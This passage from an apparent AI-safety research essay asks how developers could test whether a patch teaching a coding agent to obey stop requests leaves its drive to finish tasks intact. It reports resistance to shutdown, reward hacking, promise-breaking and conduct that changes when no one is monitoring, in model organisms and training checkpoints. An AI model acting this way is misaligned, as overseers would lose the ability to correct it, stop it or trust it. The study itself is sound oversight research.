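The probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is then $P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose "the migration is complete and untidy" has a mean of 1, "the migration is half done and tidy" has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. Then $z$ is 1, and the model picks the complete migration about 84% of the time. The fit lets researchers place hundreds of outcomes on one scale without asking about every pair.

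For a preservation test, developers would fit one scale to the starting model and another to the patched model, then compare them. Mazeika and colleagues compare models by the cosine similarity of their utilities, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. A single similarity figure for 500 assorted outcomes is a poor guide because it can hide a change in the few that matter. If all the utilities were equally far from zero and the patch reversed ten of them, the similarity would fall only to 0.96, and those ten might be the outcomes about finishing. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another anyway. The comparison should therefore focus on outcomes that bear on the objective, and the short-code control should show a clearly lower similarity.

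Outcomes that involve correcting the model need to be analyzed separately. Mazeika and colleagues tested some in which the model's preference between two things had been reversed, and found that larger models were more opposed to reversals of strong preferences. A patch that installs deference should change how a model ranks these outcomes, so any change should be treated as evidence about whether the patch was installed, not about whether the objective survived.

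People sometimes summarise a fitted scale by its *decisiveness*, the average strength of preference over pairs of outcomes. Nutter and colleagues define it as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|2P(x \succ y) - 1|\,\big]$$

Decisiveness is 0 for a model that tosses a coin every time and 1 for a model that is always certain. An agent that prefers finishing to tidiness 90% of the time scores 0.8 on that pair, and so does an agent that prefers tidiness 90% of the time, because the absolute value discards the direction. A model can therefore be equally decisive before and after a patch even if the patch reversed its preferences. Nutter and colleagues say explicitly that training may shift what a model prefers and that consistency is a separate matter.

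Decisiveness does help in interpreting the other results. *your model organisms might be fried*, a research note by a team at Arcadia Alignment, used it to look for damage in published model organisms and found that most had become less decisive than the models they came from. The note also found that decisiveness generally rises with capability, though not steadily among the most capable models. If a patched model has become much less decisive, its utilities will be noisier and less similar to the old ones, even if its preferences haven't shifted in a new direction.

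The larger problem is that these preferences may have little to do with what a model does at work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models that predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In one version of each prompt, winning would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high, and in the other, an outcome it had ranked low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is not distinguishable from chance.

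Zhou and Ackerman showed that the quality of the work could change. When they stressed the importance of doing well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, the work got worse. Without those comparisons, the null result might have meant only that the judges couldn't tell good essays from bad ones.

Mazeika and colleagues got somewhat better results with free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, which is still well below the accuracy on forced choices. A patched agent might keep its whole ranking of finished and unfinished migrations and still start choosing quick fixes in the terminal, so where the two kinds of test conflict, developers should rely on the agent's behavior in the terminal.

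### Changing what the model believes

Both tests so far only compare choices, and a model could make the same choices as before for a different reason. Developers could look for the reason by changing a belief that the old objective depends on and checking whether the choices change too.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this to find out whether models try to please their graders, the automatic processes that score their answers in reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. One copy read that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact Python construction, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other read the reverse. They used about 4,600 documents to describe each of the two preferences, and left out any description of how models behave because a model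 might have imitated it.

If a model tries to please the grader, the two copies should write different code. Højmark and colleagues measure the difference as

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is the rate at which a copy uses feature $f$, and the brackets show whether the grader $G$ and the rival authority $D$ favour $f$ or its opposite. The logit of a rate $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, which makes a change easier to see when a feature appears nearly always or hardly ever.

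An earlier version of the experiment, which described only one authority, failed because the behaviour followed every authority about equally. For example, an organism trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favours list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote list comprehensions. Setting two authorities against each other removes this problem, because the model can no longer assume that they agree.

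The most striking result comes from an honesty task in which a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the job. Højmark and colleagues tested early and late checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the opposite. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap in log-odds is about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.75 for the early one.

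They also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the kind of loop the grader preferred was 86 points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the unmodified version, and 15 points in the trained version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. The difference in scale between the two models suggests that a patched model's shift is meaningful only when compared with that of its own starting model.

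No one appears to have used contrastive beliefs to test preservation, but the adaptation is fairly clear. For an organism built to please reward models, developers could use documents much like the originals. For the coding agent, they might invent two build tools. One set of documents would describe the first tool as finishing nearly every job but leaving long code, and the second as leaving short code but often stalling. The other set would swap the descriptions. An agent that favours finishing should pick whichever tool it believes will finish, so its choice should change with the documents. The short-code control should change in the opposite direction, which makes this test harder to pass by accident than one in which the control only scores lower. Developers would run the test on two copies each of the starting model, the patched model and the control, one copy per set of documents,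 and compare how far tool choice differs within each pair.

A pass would be good evidence that the prospect of finishing still drives the patched agent's choices, but a null result would be much harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they found that models sometimes recall an implanted fact when asked about it but fail to use it in a complex task. They also tested each belief on a newly trained copy and did not broadly compare the copies with the originals on unrelated prompts. Training a patched model on the documents might disturb the patch, so developers should check that both copies still defer. Højmark and colleagues did a similar check and found that the reward hackers still hacked after the training.

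Højmark and colleagues trained three organisms, one each to please the grader, the leadership and users, and their method recovered the first two targets well. On three of the four sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing organism leaned slightly towards the grader. They blamed the organism, which other checks had shown to be the weakest of the three, and noted that it had still moved towards users compared with the unmodified model. They may well be right, but anyone whose patched model fails a preservation test will also be tempted to blame something other than the patch, so they should decide beforehand which explanations they would accept. Højmark and colleagues also concede that all three organisms probably learned surface-level patterns, so a large gap doesn't establish that an objective is deep.

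*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up, suggests an easier way to change a belief: write it into the opening of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. This would miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down. The paper also gives "your actions are not monitored" as an example of a belief to vary. Varying that belief would test the patched model's deference more than its drive to finish, and it leads to a measure called the oversight flip, which is the model's compliance rate when monitored minus its rate when unmonitored.

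### Brief retraining on something else

If the patch only covers the old resistance, a little further training might remove the patch. Developers could briefly fine-tune the patched agent on data that mentions neither finishing nor stopping, such as recipes or ordinary coding questions, and then repeat the shutdown tests. If the agent starts ignoring stop requests again, the new data can't have taught it to resist, so the resistance must have remained in the weights.

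What comes back when the patch wears away might not be the objective, however. Agents may have a general habit of carrying on with whatever they were doing, and removing the patch would expose that habit whatever their objective was. The short-code agent is an essential control for this. If it also starts ignoring stop requests after the same patch and the same recipes, what came back had little to do with a preference for finishing. Developers should also repeat the ordinary choice scenarios on the retrained agent.

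Nobody seems to have published exactly this experiment. The nearest is *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, which compared how fast models relearn a behaviour. It used the organism that argues against shutdown when told that nobody reviews its replies, four others with different faults and the same trigger, and five controls that never misbehaved. Ten attempts to trick the models into revealing the behaviour produced it equally often in organisms and controls. The researchers then trained every model for 100 steps on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, updating only a small random share of the parameters, and the organisms learned it faster. For most behaviours, the difference was clearest when the training updated between 3% and 10% of the parameters. No model learned the behaviour when too few parameters were updated, and the controls learned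 it as fast as the organisms when all of them were.

The training examples didn't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For an *AuditBench* model trained to express scepticism about certain AI legislation, the researchers used examples that dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment. The model still learned these faster than the unmodified model did.

Developers could adapt this method by training the patched agent and its control on a few examples of ignoring stop requests and seeing which learns faster. This is a weaker test than retraining on recipes, because the examples now contain the behaviour the developers are looking for, so the only evidence is the difference in speed. The organisms in the experiment also still had their behaviour intact behind a trigger. Nobody has shown that the method can distinguish an objective that survived from one that training only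 partly overwrote, since both might come back quickly.

A failure is even weaker evidence. If the agent still stops after the recipes, the patch may just be durable, and a durable patch can sit on top of an unchanged objective. Developers shouldn't require a pass, because this is the one test that a well-made surface patch might be expected to fail.

### Probes, and labels that certify themselves

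The remaining option is to look inside the model. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, fitted to predict something researchers have already measured. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had models choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a probe of the form

$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

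to predict the utility from the activations $x$. On tasks the probe had not seen, the correlation between predicted and measured utility was about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. In Gemma, adding the direction $w$ to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. The probe had evidently found something that takes part in the choice.

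Such a probe, trained on the starting model, may still predict the patched model's preferences even if the patch has changed them, so its success wouldn't show that the original preferences survived. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on a model's default persona, then applied it when the model had an "evil" persona. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones under the default persona, but 1.15 points above them under the evil persona. The two personas' preferences had a slight negative correlation (−0.15), yet the probe's predictions correlated positively with the evil persona's preferences (+0.24).

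The probe thus measures whatever the model currently favours. If a patch turned the finishing agent into a short-code agent, the old probe might still work well and give short code the high scores. To learn whether the objective survived, developers would have to compare the probe's scores for each outcome before and after the patch, then check them against the model's choices, which would provide most of the evidence.

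Another approach is to train a model to report its own changes. Yoshida and colleagues collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face and measured how each one's responses to harmful requests had shifted from those of its base model. They then trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe this shift in words. The adapter generalised to fine-tuned models and safety categories it had not been trained on. An adapter for objectives would need a large collection of models whose objectives had changed by known amounts, which nobody has. But the study's labels are a good example to follow because they came from measured behaviour.

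Labels that come from an interpretability tool can show only whether another tool agrees with it. Suppose developers train a probe, find that it gives similar readings before and after the patch, and label the patched agent "shallow". They then use the agent to evaluate a new tool, which also classifies it as shallow. If the patch had replaced the objective in a way that probes can't detect, both tools would be wrong, but the new one would be scored as correct. A better tool that detected the replacement would be scored as incorrect.

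A milder form of the problem can arise even when every label is correct. If developers build twenty patched models and keep the eight on which a probe gives a clean reading, they have selected a test set that suits probes. Szablewski and colleagues found that how easily a tool reads an organism depends heavily on how it was trained. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of their organisms and found that the logit lens, a simple tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, did better on organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Choosing organisms by their probe readings would add another bias.

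Developers can still use probes to decide what to test. If a probe suggests that the patched agent now values short code, they can write two hundred more scenarios in which an agent must choose between keeping the code short and finishing the task. They can then run the starting model, the patched model and the control on these scenarios, and base the label on what the agents choose.

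## Training only the late layers

A simple way to limit what a patch can change is to train only part of the model. Developers freeze the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and layers 1 to $k$, then fine-tune the remaining layers on transcripts in which the coding agent stops when asked. They would probably mix in samples of its ordinary work so that it doesn't learn to stop everywhere. In a 32-layer model with $k=24$, only the last eight layers change. Developers hope that the drive to finish sits in the frozen layers and that the late layers learn only a new response to stop requests.

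### What freezing guarantees

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write the residual-stream update in a form that separates the two main parts of a layer:

$$X^{l+1} = X^l + A^l + M^l$$

$X^l$ holds the vectors at all token positions as they enter layer $l$. Attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, adds $A^l$. The MLP, a small network that processes each position separately, adds $M^l$. Both $A^l$ and $M^l$ depend only on $X^l$ and the layer's weights.

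Suppose the starting model and the patched model read the same tokens. The frozen embeddings give both models the same $X^1$. Layer 1 has the same weights in both, so it adds the same $A^1$ and $M^1$, and $X^2$ is the same too. Repeating the step up to layer $k$ shows that $X^{k+1}$ is identical in the two models, apart from rounding. This holds whatever the training data contained and however long the training lasted. An adapter restricted to the late layers gives the same guarantee. (Some models use a single matrix both for the embeddings and for the final comparison with the vocabulary. Developers have to freeze that matrix as well, or training the output will change the input.)

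Because the early layers are frozen, a probe that reads one of them, such as layer 20, will give exactly the same scores on the same text before and after the patch. Its scores therefore can't show whether the late layers have learned to favour short code over finishing the task. An interpretability tool could also detect the freezing without detecting shallow deference, because the original and patched models match up to layer $k$ and then suddenly differ.

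### Where the guarantee stops

The frozen layers are guaranteed to compute the same activations in both models only while the models read the same tokens, and an agent writes much of what it later reads. If the starting model's second command runs the full test suite and the patched model's runs a single test, the terminal returns different output. From then on, the frozen layers process different text and compute different activations. In a job of fifty commands, the guarantee may cover only the first one or two.

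Even on identical text, the late layers have a say in every choice. Adding up the updates gives

$$X^{\text{final}} = X^{k+1} + \sum_{l=k+1}^{L}\left(A^l + M^l\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. As explained earlier, the gap in log-probability between "stop" and "continue" is the product of the final vector with a fixed vector $v$ (ignoring a rescaling step before the output). Suppose that, after a stop request, the frozen layers contribute −3 to this gap and the late layers contribute +1. The total is −2, and the agent carries on. If the patch raises the late contribution to +6, the total becomes +3 and the agent stops, although the frozen layers still contribute −3.

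That −3 does not mean the old objective is still there, because the same sum applies to choices that have nothing to do with stopping. If the frozen layers contribute +3 in favour of a reliable method over a quick fix, and retraining moves the late contribution to −6, the agent will pick the quick fix every time. Its choices no longer favour finishing, so by the definition used here the objective is gone, even though the frozen weights have not changed.

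A model can keep representing information it no longer uses. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi et al., 2020) examined BERT, an early transformer mostly fine-tuned for tasks such as labelling sentences. Previous work had shown that fine-tuned models often ignored grammar and relied on crude cues such as shared words. Merchant and colleagues could still recover grammatical structure from the fine-tuned models' activations almost as well as before fine-tuning.

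The objective might also have been in the trained layers from the start. The frozen layers might estimate how long each method will take and how likely it is to work, while layer 28 weighs these two estimates against each other. Training layers 25 to 32 could then overwrite that weighing.

### Do values sit early and behaviour late?

The recipe assumes that early layers hold what a model believes or values and late layers hold what it does in particular situations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) describe fine-tuning this way in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, citing Hong and colleagues. However, Hong and colleagues studied unlearning, in which developers fine-tune a model to stop producing certain knowledge. They asked why two 7-billion-parameter models appeared to forget well-known concepts such as Harry Potter, using ten concepts for each model.

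Hong and colleagues treat an MLP as a kind of memory. One set of weights computes a coefficient for each of many patterns, measuring how strongly the input matches it. Another set stores a *value vector* for each pattern, and the MLP outputs the sum of these vectors weighted by the coefficients. In separate tests, they restored the original value vectors and the original coefficients in the unlearned model. They scored each test by how closely the model's outputs returned to those of the original, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no improvement. Restoring the value vectors scored below 0.001, while restoring only the coefficients in the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more.

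So the stored knowledge had survived, and the forgetting showed up in how strongly the last layers activated it. That is encouraging for a patch meant to leave what is underneath intact, but the result concerns facts about Harry Potter, not deference to oversight. It also doesn't show that training had mainly changed the late *weights*, because the coefficients are activations and depend on everything the earlier layers do. Even if training had changed only layer 15, restoring the coefficients in layers 30 to 32 could still repair much of the output. Hong and colleagues in fact found that restoring attention also helped restore the final layers' coefficients.

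Brazilek and Tidmarsh's own results do not fit well with the idea that training on documents puts values into early layers that later fine-tuning hardly changes. They trained a model on documents meant to instil compassion for animals, and it did better on their test than a model trained on question-and-answer pairs. But the advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction tuning. If the values were in layers that this tuning hardly changed, they should have kept affecting the answers. They may have survived without affecting the answers, but then they would be of little use as an objective.

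The general idea is much older. *What Would Elsa Do?* (2019) traces it to image classifiers, whose first layers detected edges and corners while their last layers responded to particular classes of object. For language models, an early source is *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), which found that fine-tuning changed attention patterns most in the last two layers on every task but one. Merchant and colleagues found the same tendency in BERT's activations, though it varied greatly between tasks. They also froze the bottom layers, one more at a time, and retrained the rest. Performance at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell little unless they froze the last two of the 12 layers. Performance at answering questions about a passage fell once only three layers could change. Grammatical parsing got worse with fewer layers frozen than either of these tasks, and fine-tuning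 for it had altered activations from about layer 4 or 5. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) confirmed that the lower layers changed less, and found that even the higher ones still resembled their originals.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared models of 1 to 32 billion parameters before and after supervised fine-tuning. In the largest model, the similarity between the original and fine-tuned activations, where 1 means they match, stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 by the last layer. The attention weights also changed most in the top layers. But Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning spreads its changes about evenly across layers.

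But the layers that change most aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models for *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* and found that weights changed more in layers closer to the output. However, larger changes predicted better performance most strongly in layers about 60% of the way up. Zhao and colleagues found that training only the top fifth or only the bottom fifth of the layers gave worse results than training the middle.

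*DiaBlo* (2025) reports the closest thing to a direct test of late-only training. It fine-tuned Llama3-8B on one block of eight layers at a time and measured accuracy on school maths problems:

| Layers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.67% |
| 8–15 | 58.92% |
| 16–23 | 40.47% |
| 24–31 | 31.63% |

This suggests that training only the late layers may have trouble instilling deference at all. But stopping on request is surely easier than arithmetic, and may need as little depth as BERT's easiest task. Recognising a stop request buried in a long terminal log, or telling a genuine request from a fake one, could need more depth.

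*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) restored four layers at a time to their original weights after fine-tuning. Restoring layers 0 to 3 reduced performance most for four of the five training sets. For one of them, the score was 2.8, compared with 50 or more when any other group was restored. The paper concludes that fine-tuning makes substantial changes to the lower layers too. However, some of the drop may occur because the later layers were trained on inputs from the altered early layers. They might fail on the original inputs even if the early changes did nothing useful by themselves.

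Research on safety behaviour also fits this picture poorly. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreaking of Large Models by Freeze Training*, found safety-relevant behaviour more sensitive to changes in lower layers than in upper ones. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions in the weights that affect only safety. They took the directions in which safety training had changed five models most, then kept only the part of a later update that lay along them. This strengthened the effects of useful and harmful training alike. Removing those directions from an update trained on a mixture of maths and harmful examples reduced both harmfulness and maths ability. Their work is about directions rather than depth, so deference and the objective could still occupy different layers, but it is a reason not to assume that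 a model's good conduct is stored separately from its other abilities.

A more awkward problem for the recipe is that the starting model's objective also comes from fine-tuning, on documents or preference pairs. If fine-tuning acts mostly on late layers, the objective is probably in the late layers that the patch retrains. Developers could try to avoid this by training only layers 1 to $k$ when they implant the objective and only the later layers when they patch the model. The *DiaBlo* figures suggest that early layers can learn a good deal alone. Nobody seems to have tried implanting an objective this way, and the late layers would still have to turn it into choices.

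### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) contributed much to the idea that fine-tuning adds a thin covering to an otherwise unchanged model, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They worked mostly with toy transformers. They compiled some directly from a short program, so they knew exactly what those models computed, and trained others on strings generated by an artificial grammar.

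In the main experiment, models learned to count how often certain letters occur in a string, with far more practice on *a* than on *b*. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned them to count *b*, using strings in which there was often or always exactly one more *b* than *a*. The fine-tuned models seemed to count *a* and add one, which works on strings with that pattern, but they failed on strings without it. Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*, and could often locate it in particular components in the latter half of the network.

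After fine-tuning at a low learning rate (the size of each training step), deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count *a*. Linear probes could still decode the number of *a*'s from the activations between layers. Retraining on the original task also restored the counting ability, within 100 to 1,000 steps if the model had practised *b* enough beforehand. If it had hardly practised *b*, recovery took about 3,000 steps, against 4,500 for a comparison model that had never specialised in *a*, which is a much less impressive difference. At a higher learning rate, the probes sometimes did worse, so fine-tuning could damage the underlying ability.

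The researchers repeated the work on small models that write children's stories, fine-tuning the models to avoid plot twists. After one version of this training, 12% of stories contained a twist. Thirty steps of retraining raised that to 56%. A control model that had never seen twists also started at 12% and reached 31% after the same number of steps.

Work on larger models has found something similar for knowledge. Hong and colleagues recovered most of the knowledge a model had supposedly unlearned. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, concluded that existing methods tend either to leave knowledge that a prompt emphasising the right keywords can recover, or to wreck the model's general performance.

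None of this shows that an *objective* survives fine-tuning. On Jain and colleagues' definition, a model has a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right answer, so freezing layers 1 to $k$ automatically preserves every capability readable from those layers. But an agent retrained to favour short code still has to work out which programs will run, so a readout of "will this method finish the job?" may stay accurate even if the agent no longer aims to finish it. Quick relearning doesn't show that the objective survived either, because an agent that knows how to finish jobs could soon learn to favour finishing them again even if it had stopped.

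### Checks for this recipe

The best way to pick $k$ is to try several values, as Merchant and colleagues did. For a 32-layer model, developers might train patches with $k$ at 8, 16, 24 and 28, then run the shutdown tests and the ordinary choice scenarios on each. They should compare preservation only among patches that install deference equally well. A patch with $k=31$ that barely makes the agent stop will probably leave its other choices unchanged too, but that isn't evidence for freezing. They also need fresh scenarios for the final test, because the best of several patches will have scored well partly by luck.

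A second set of training runs would test whether freezing protects the model's objective. At each $k$, developers can train the late layers to favour short code over finishing the task. If training eight late layers is enough to replace the objective, then freezing the other 24 didn't protect it, and any preservation in the patched model came from the choice of training data. The ideal $k$ would leave enough trainable layers to learn to stop but too few to learn a new objective. Such a value might exist, because BERT's tasks differed in the depth of change they needed, but "prefer short code" may be no harder to learn than "stop when asked". Even if the late layers failed to learn one substitute objective, they might still learn another.

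Developers can avoid the problem of diverging transcripts by feeding both models the same fixed text. They record the starting model at work, run both models over the recording, and compare the models' next-token probabilities at every point. The activations up to layer $k$ should match. If they don't, something that should have been frozen has changed. Above layer $k$, the two models should differ sharply after stop requests and very little elsewhere. If, with no stop request in the text, the starting model gives a thorough test run a probability of 0.9 and the patched model gives it 0.5, the patch has changed more than deference. Developers should look past the start of each answer, because a patch may act mainly on the first few tokens.

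Recordings of the starting model leave out situations that only a deferential agent gets into. For example, a user might ask the patched agent to stop, review its work themselves and then tell it to carry on. What the agent does next is a good test of whether it still favours finishing. So developers should also run the starting model's late layers on the *patched* model's transcripts. Because the two models share layers 1 to $k$, this shows what the whole starting model would do next at each point. If the models disagree on ordinary choices, the patch has changed something it shouldn't have. But if the old late layers would ignore a stop request that the patched agent obeyed, that doesn't show whether the patch preserved the model's other behaviour, because swapping all the old late layers back in removes the patch.

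Developers can learn more by restoring only some of the late layers. If restoring the old weights in layers 29 to 32 makes the agent ignore stop requests again without changing its ordinary choices, then those layers carry much of the deference and little else that the patch changed. If its ordinary choices shift as well, the patch has probably mixed changes to deference with changes to those choices. The restored layers have never run with the retrained ones around them, so developers should first check that the hybrid model can still write a working program.

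## Training a low-rank adapter

Freezing early layers restricts where in the coding agent a patch can act. A low-rank adapter can act in every layer, but it lets each weight matrix change in only a few independent directions. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method to save memory, not to protect anything inside the model. (LoRA is short for low-rank adaptation.) Developers freeze all the original weights and train a small addition to some or all of the matrices:

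$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W$ is an original matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and $W'$ is the matrix the patched model uses instead. $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $r$ is the rank. Developers choose the constant $\alpha$, and the fraction $\alpha/r$ scales the addition. $B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins from an exact copy of the starting model.

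Full fine-tuning trains all $mn$ numbers in an $m \times n$ matrix, while an adapter of rank $r$ trains $r(m+n)$. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers, a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192, and a rank-8 adapter trains 65,536. At rank 2,048, the adapter trains as many numbers as full fine-tuning.

### What low rank limits

At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$. When a vector $x$ enters the matrix, the adapter adds this to the output:

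$$\alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,b$$

The number $a \cdot x$ measures how far the input points along $a$, and the adapter multiplies $b$ by that number and adds the result to the output. Two inputs with the same $a \cdot x$ get the same addition, however much they differ otherwise. An adapter of rank 8 takes eight such measurements and can push the output in eight directions. In the best case for a patch, $a \cdot x$ is large only after someone has asked the agent to stop, and $b$ pushes it towards stopping.

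The formula does not limit the size of the adapter's update. *An Emergent Mirage* used a rank-1 adapter with $\alpha = 256$, which multiplies $BA$ by 256, and rank-32 adapters with $\alpha = 64$, which multiply it by 2.

A low-rank adapter can also affect behavior in many situations. If $a$ points along a component that nearly all inputs share, the adapter adds much the same vector at every token, whether the agent is debugging or writing a recipe. Later layers may then respond to the altered vectors differently in each case. Developers also usually adapt many matrices, each with its own directions.

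A single direction can even reverse a preference. Suppose the part of the matrix's output along some direction $u$ (of length 1) scores how likely a method is to finish the job, and the agent picks the method with the highest score. Let $a = W^\top u$, $b = -2u$ and $\alpha = 1$. The new score is then

$$u \cdot W'x = u \cdot Wx - 2\,(u \cdot Wx) = -\,u \cdot Wx$$

The agent now chooses whichever method is least likely to finish. Real models probably don't store objectives this neatly, but Gilg and colleagues reversed a model's choice between two tasks by adding and subtracting one direction in its activations. An agent patched with only 8,192 trained numbers might therefore have a completely different objective.

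### A small adapter can have broad effects

The clearest evidence that small adapters can have broad effects comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad data gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with a single rank-1 adapter. Their experiments also produced models whose answers were 99% coherent, compared with 67% in earlier work, and showed the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

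*An Emergent Mirage* reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B and raised doubts about how robust it is. The researchers trained the model on risky answers to questions about money, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again. They regularly tested it on eight harmless questions, sampling 50 answers to each. A second model scored each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and answers that scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned. Misaligned answers became much more common after the first round of training on risky answers, with both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters.

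About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and further risky training seemed unable to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Turner and colleagues had reported a sudden change in the adapter when it learned the misaligned behaviour, but *An Emergent Mirage* found no such change that reliably matched the model's behaviour. The study therefore casts doubt on how easily the misalignment goes away and what it looks like inside the model, but it confirms that a rank-1 adapter can have effects well outside its training topic.

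Training a larger adapter on the same data can have narrower effects. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, sampled 800 answers at each adapter rank and scored them the same way.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, % of all answers | Misaligned, % of coherent prose answers |
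|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

The second column matters because models trained on code tend to answer everything in code, which could hide misalignment. In a separate comparison, models trained with rank-32 adapters gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for fully fine-tuned models.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a general "misaligned persona" that the model already contains. With more capacity, the model can learn the narrow skill directly. In support, they found that low-rank training moved the model's activations towards a direction associated with misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away. When they penalised full fine-tuning for moving far from the original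 weights, broad misalignment stayed at about 1% or less, so keeping the change small was not enough to cause it.

The pattern may not hold widely. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no peak at low rank on this data. When the 32-billion-parameter model was fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice instead, about 22% of its answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt studied only one model family, and some of their results come from a single training run.

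Still, the explanation suggests a specific way a deference patch could go wrong. An agent trained through a rank-1 adapter to stop when asked might become more passive in general, because the starting model already has some tendency toward passivity that training can strengthen. It would then obey stop requests but also give up on difficult migrations when nobody had asked it to. Developers could test for this by training patches at ranks 1, 8 and 64, matching the resulting agents on how often they stop when asked, and comparing their choices on ordinary tasks, where the rank-1 adapter might cause the most disruption.

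In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on bad answers in twelve categories, combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to other topics than to other tasks. If the side effects of patches spread similarly, a patch trained on stop requests during software repairs might carry over to the same kind of request in accounting, but affect other kinds of work less.

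They also found that training on good answers from almost any of the twelve categories brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. This is a concern for developers who implant the finishing objective by narrow fine-tuning, because well-behaved examples meant only to teach stopping might also remove the objective. An implanted objective may be more durable than a tendency to give bad advice, but developers shouldn't assume it is. Researchers have used rank-8 adapters to implant objectives, so low rank doesn't restrict training to surface behaviour.

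### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Adapters can also learn their training tasks well. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to work by the company Thinking Machines, a properly configured adapter can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. The main reason to use an adapter for a patch would be that it changes less of the model's existing behavior.

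Studies usually measure this disturbance as *forgetting*, meaning that the model gets worse at unrelated tasks or at predicting ordinary text. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that adapters usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even when both learned the new task equally well, but adapters trained at high learning rates caused more. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train few parameters and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. One of the three exceptions was a LoRA run with a high learning rate.

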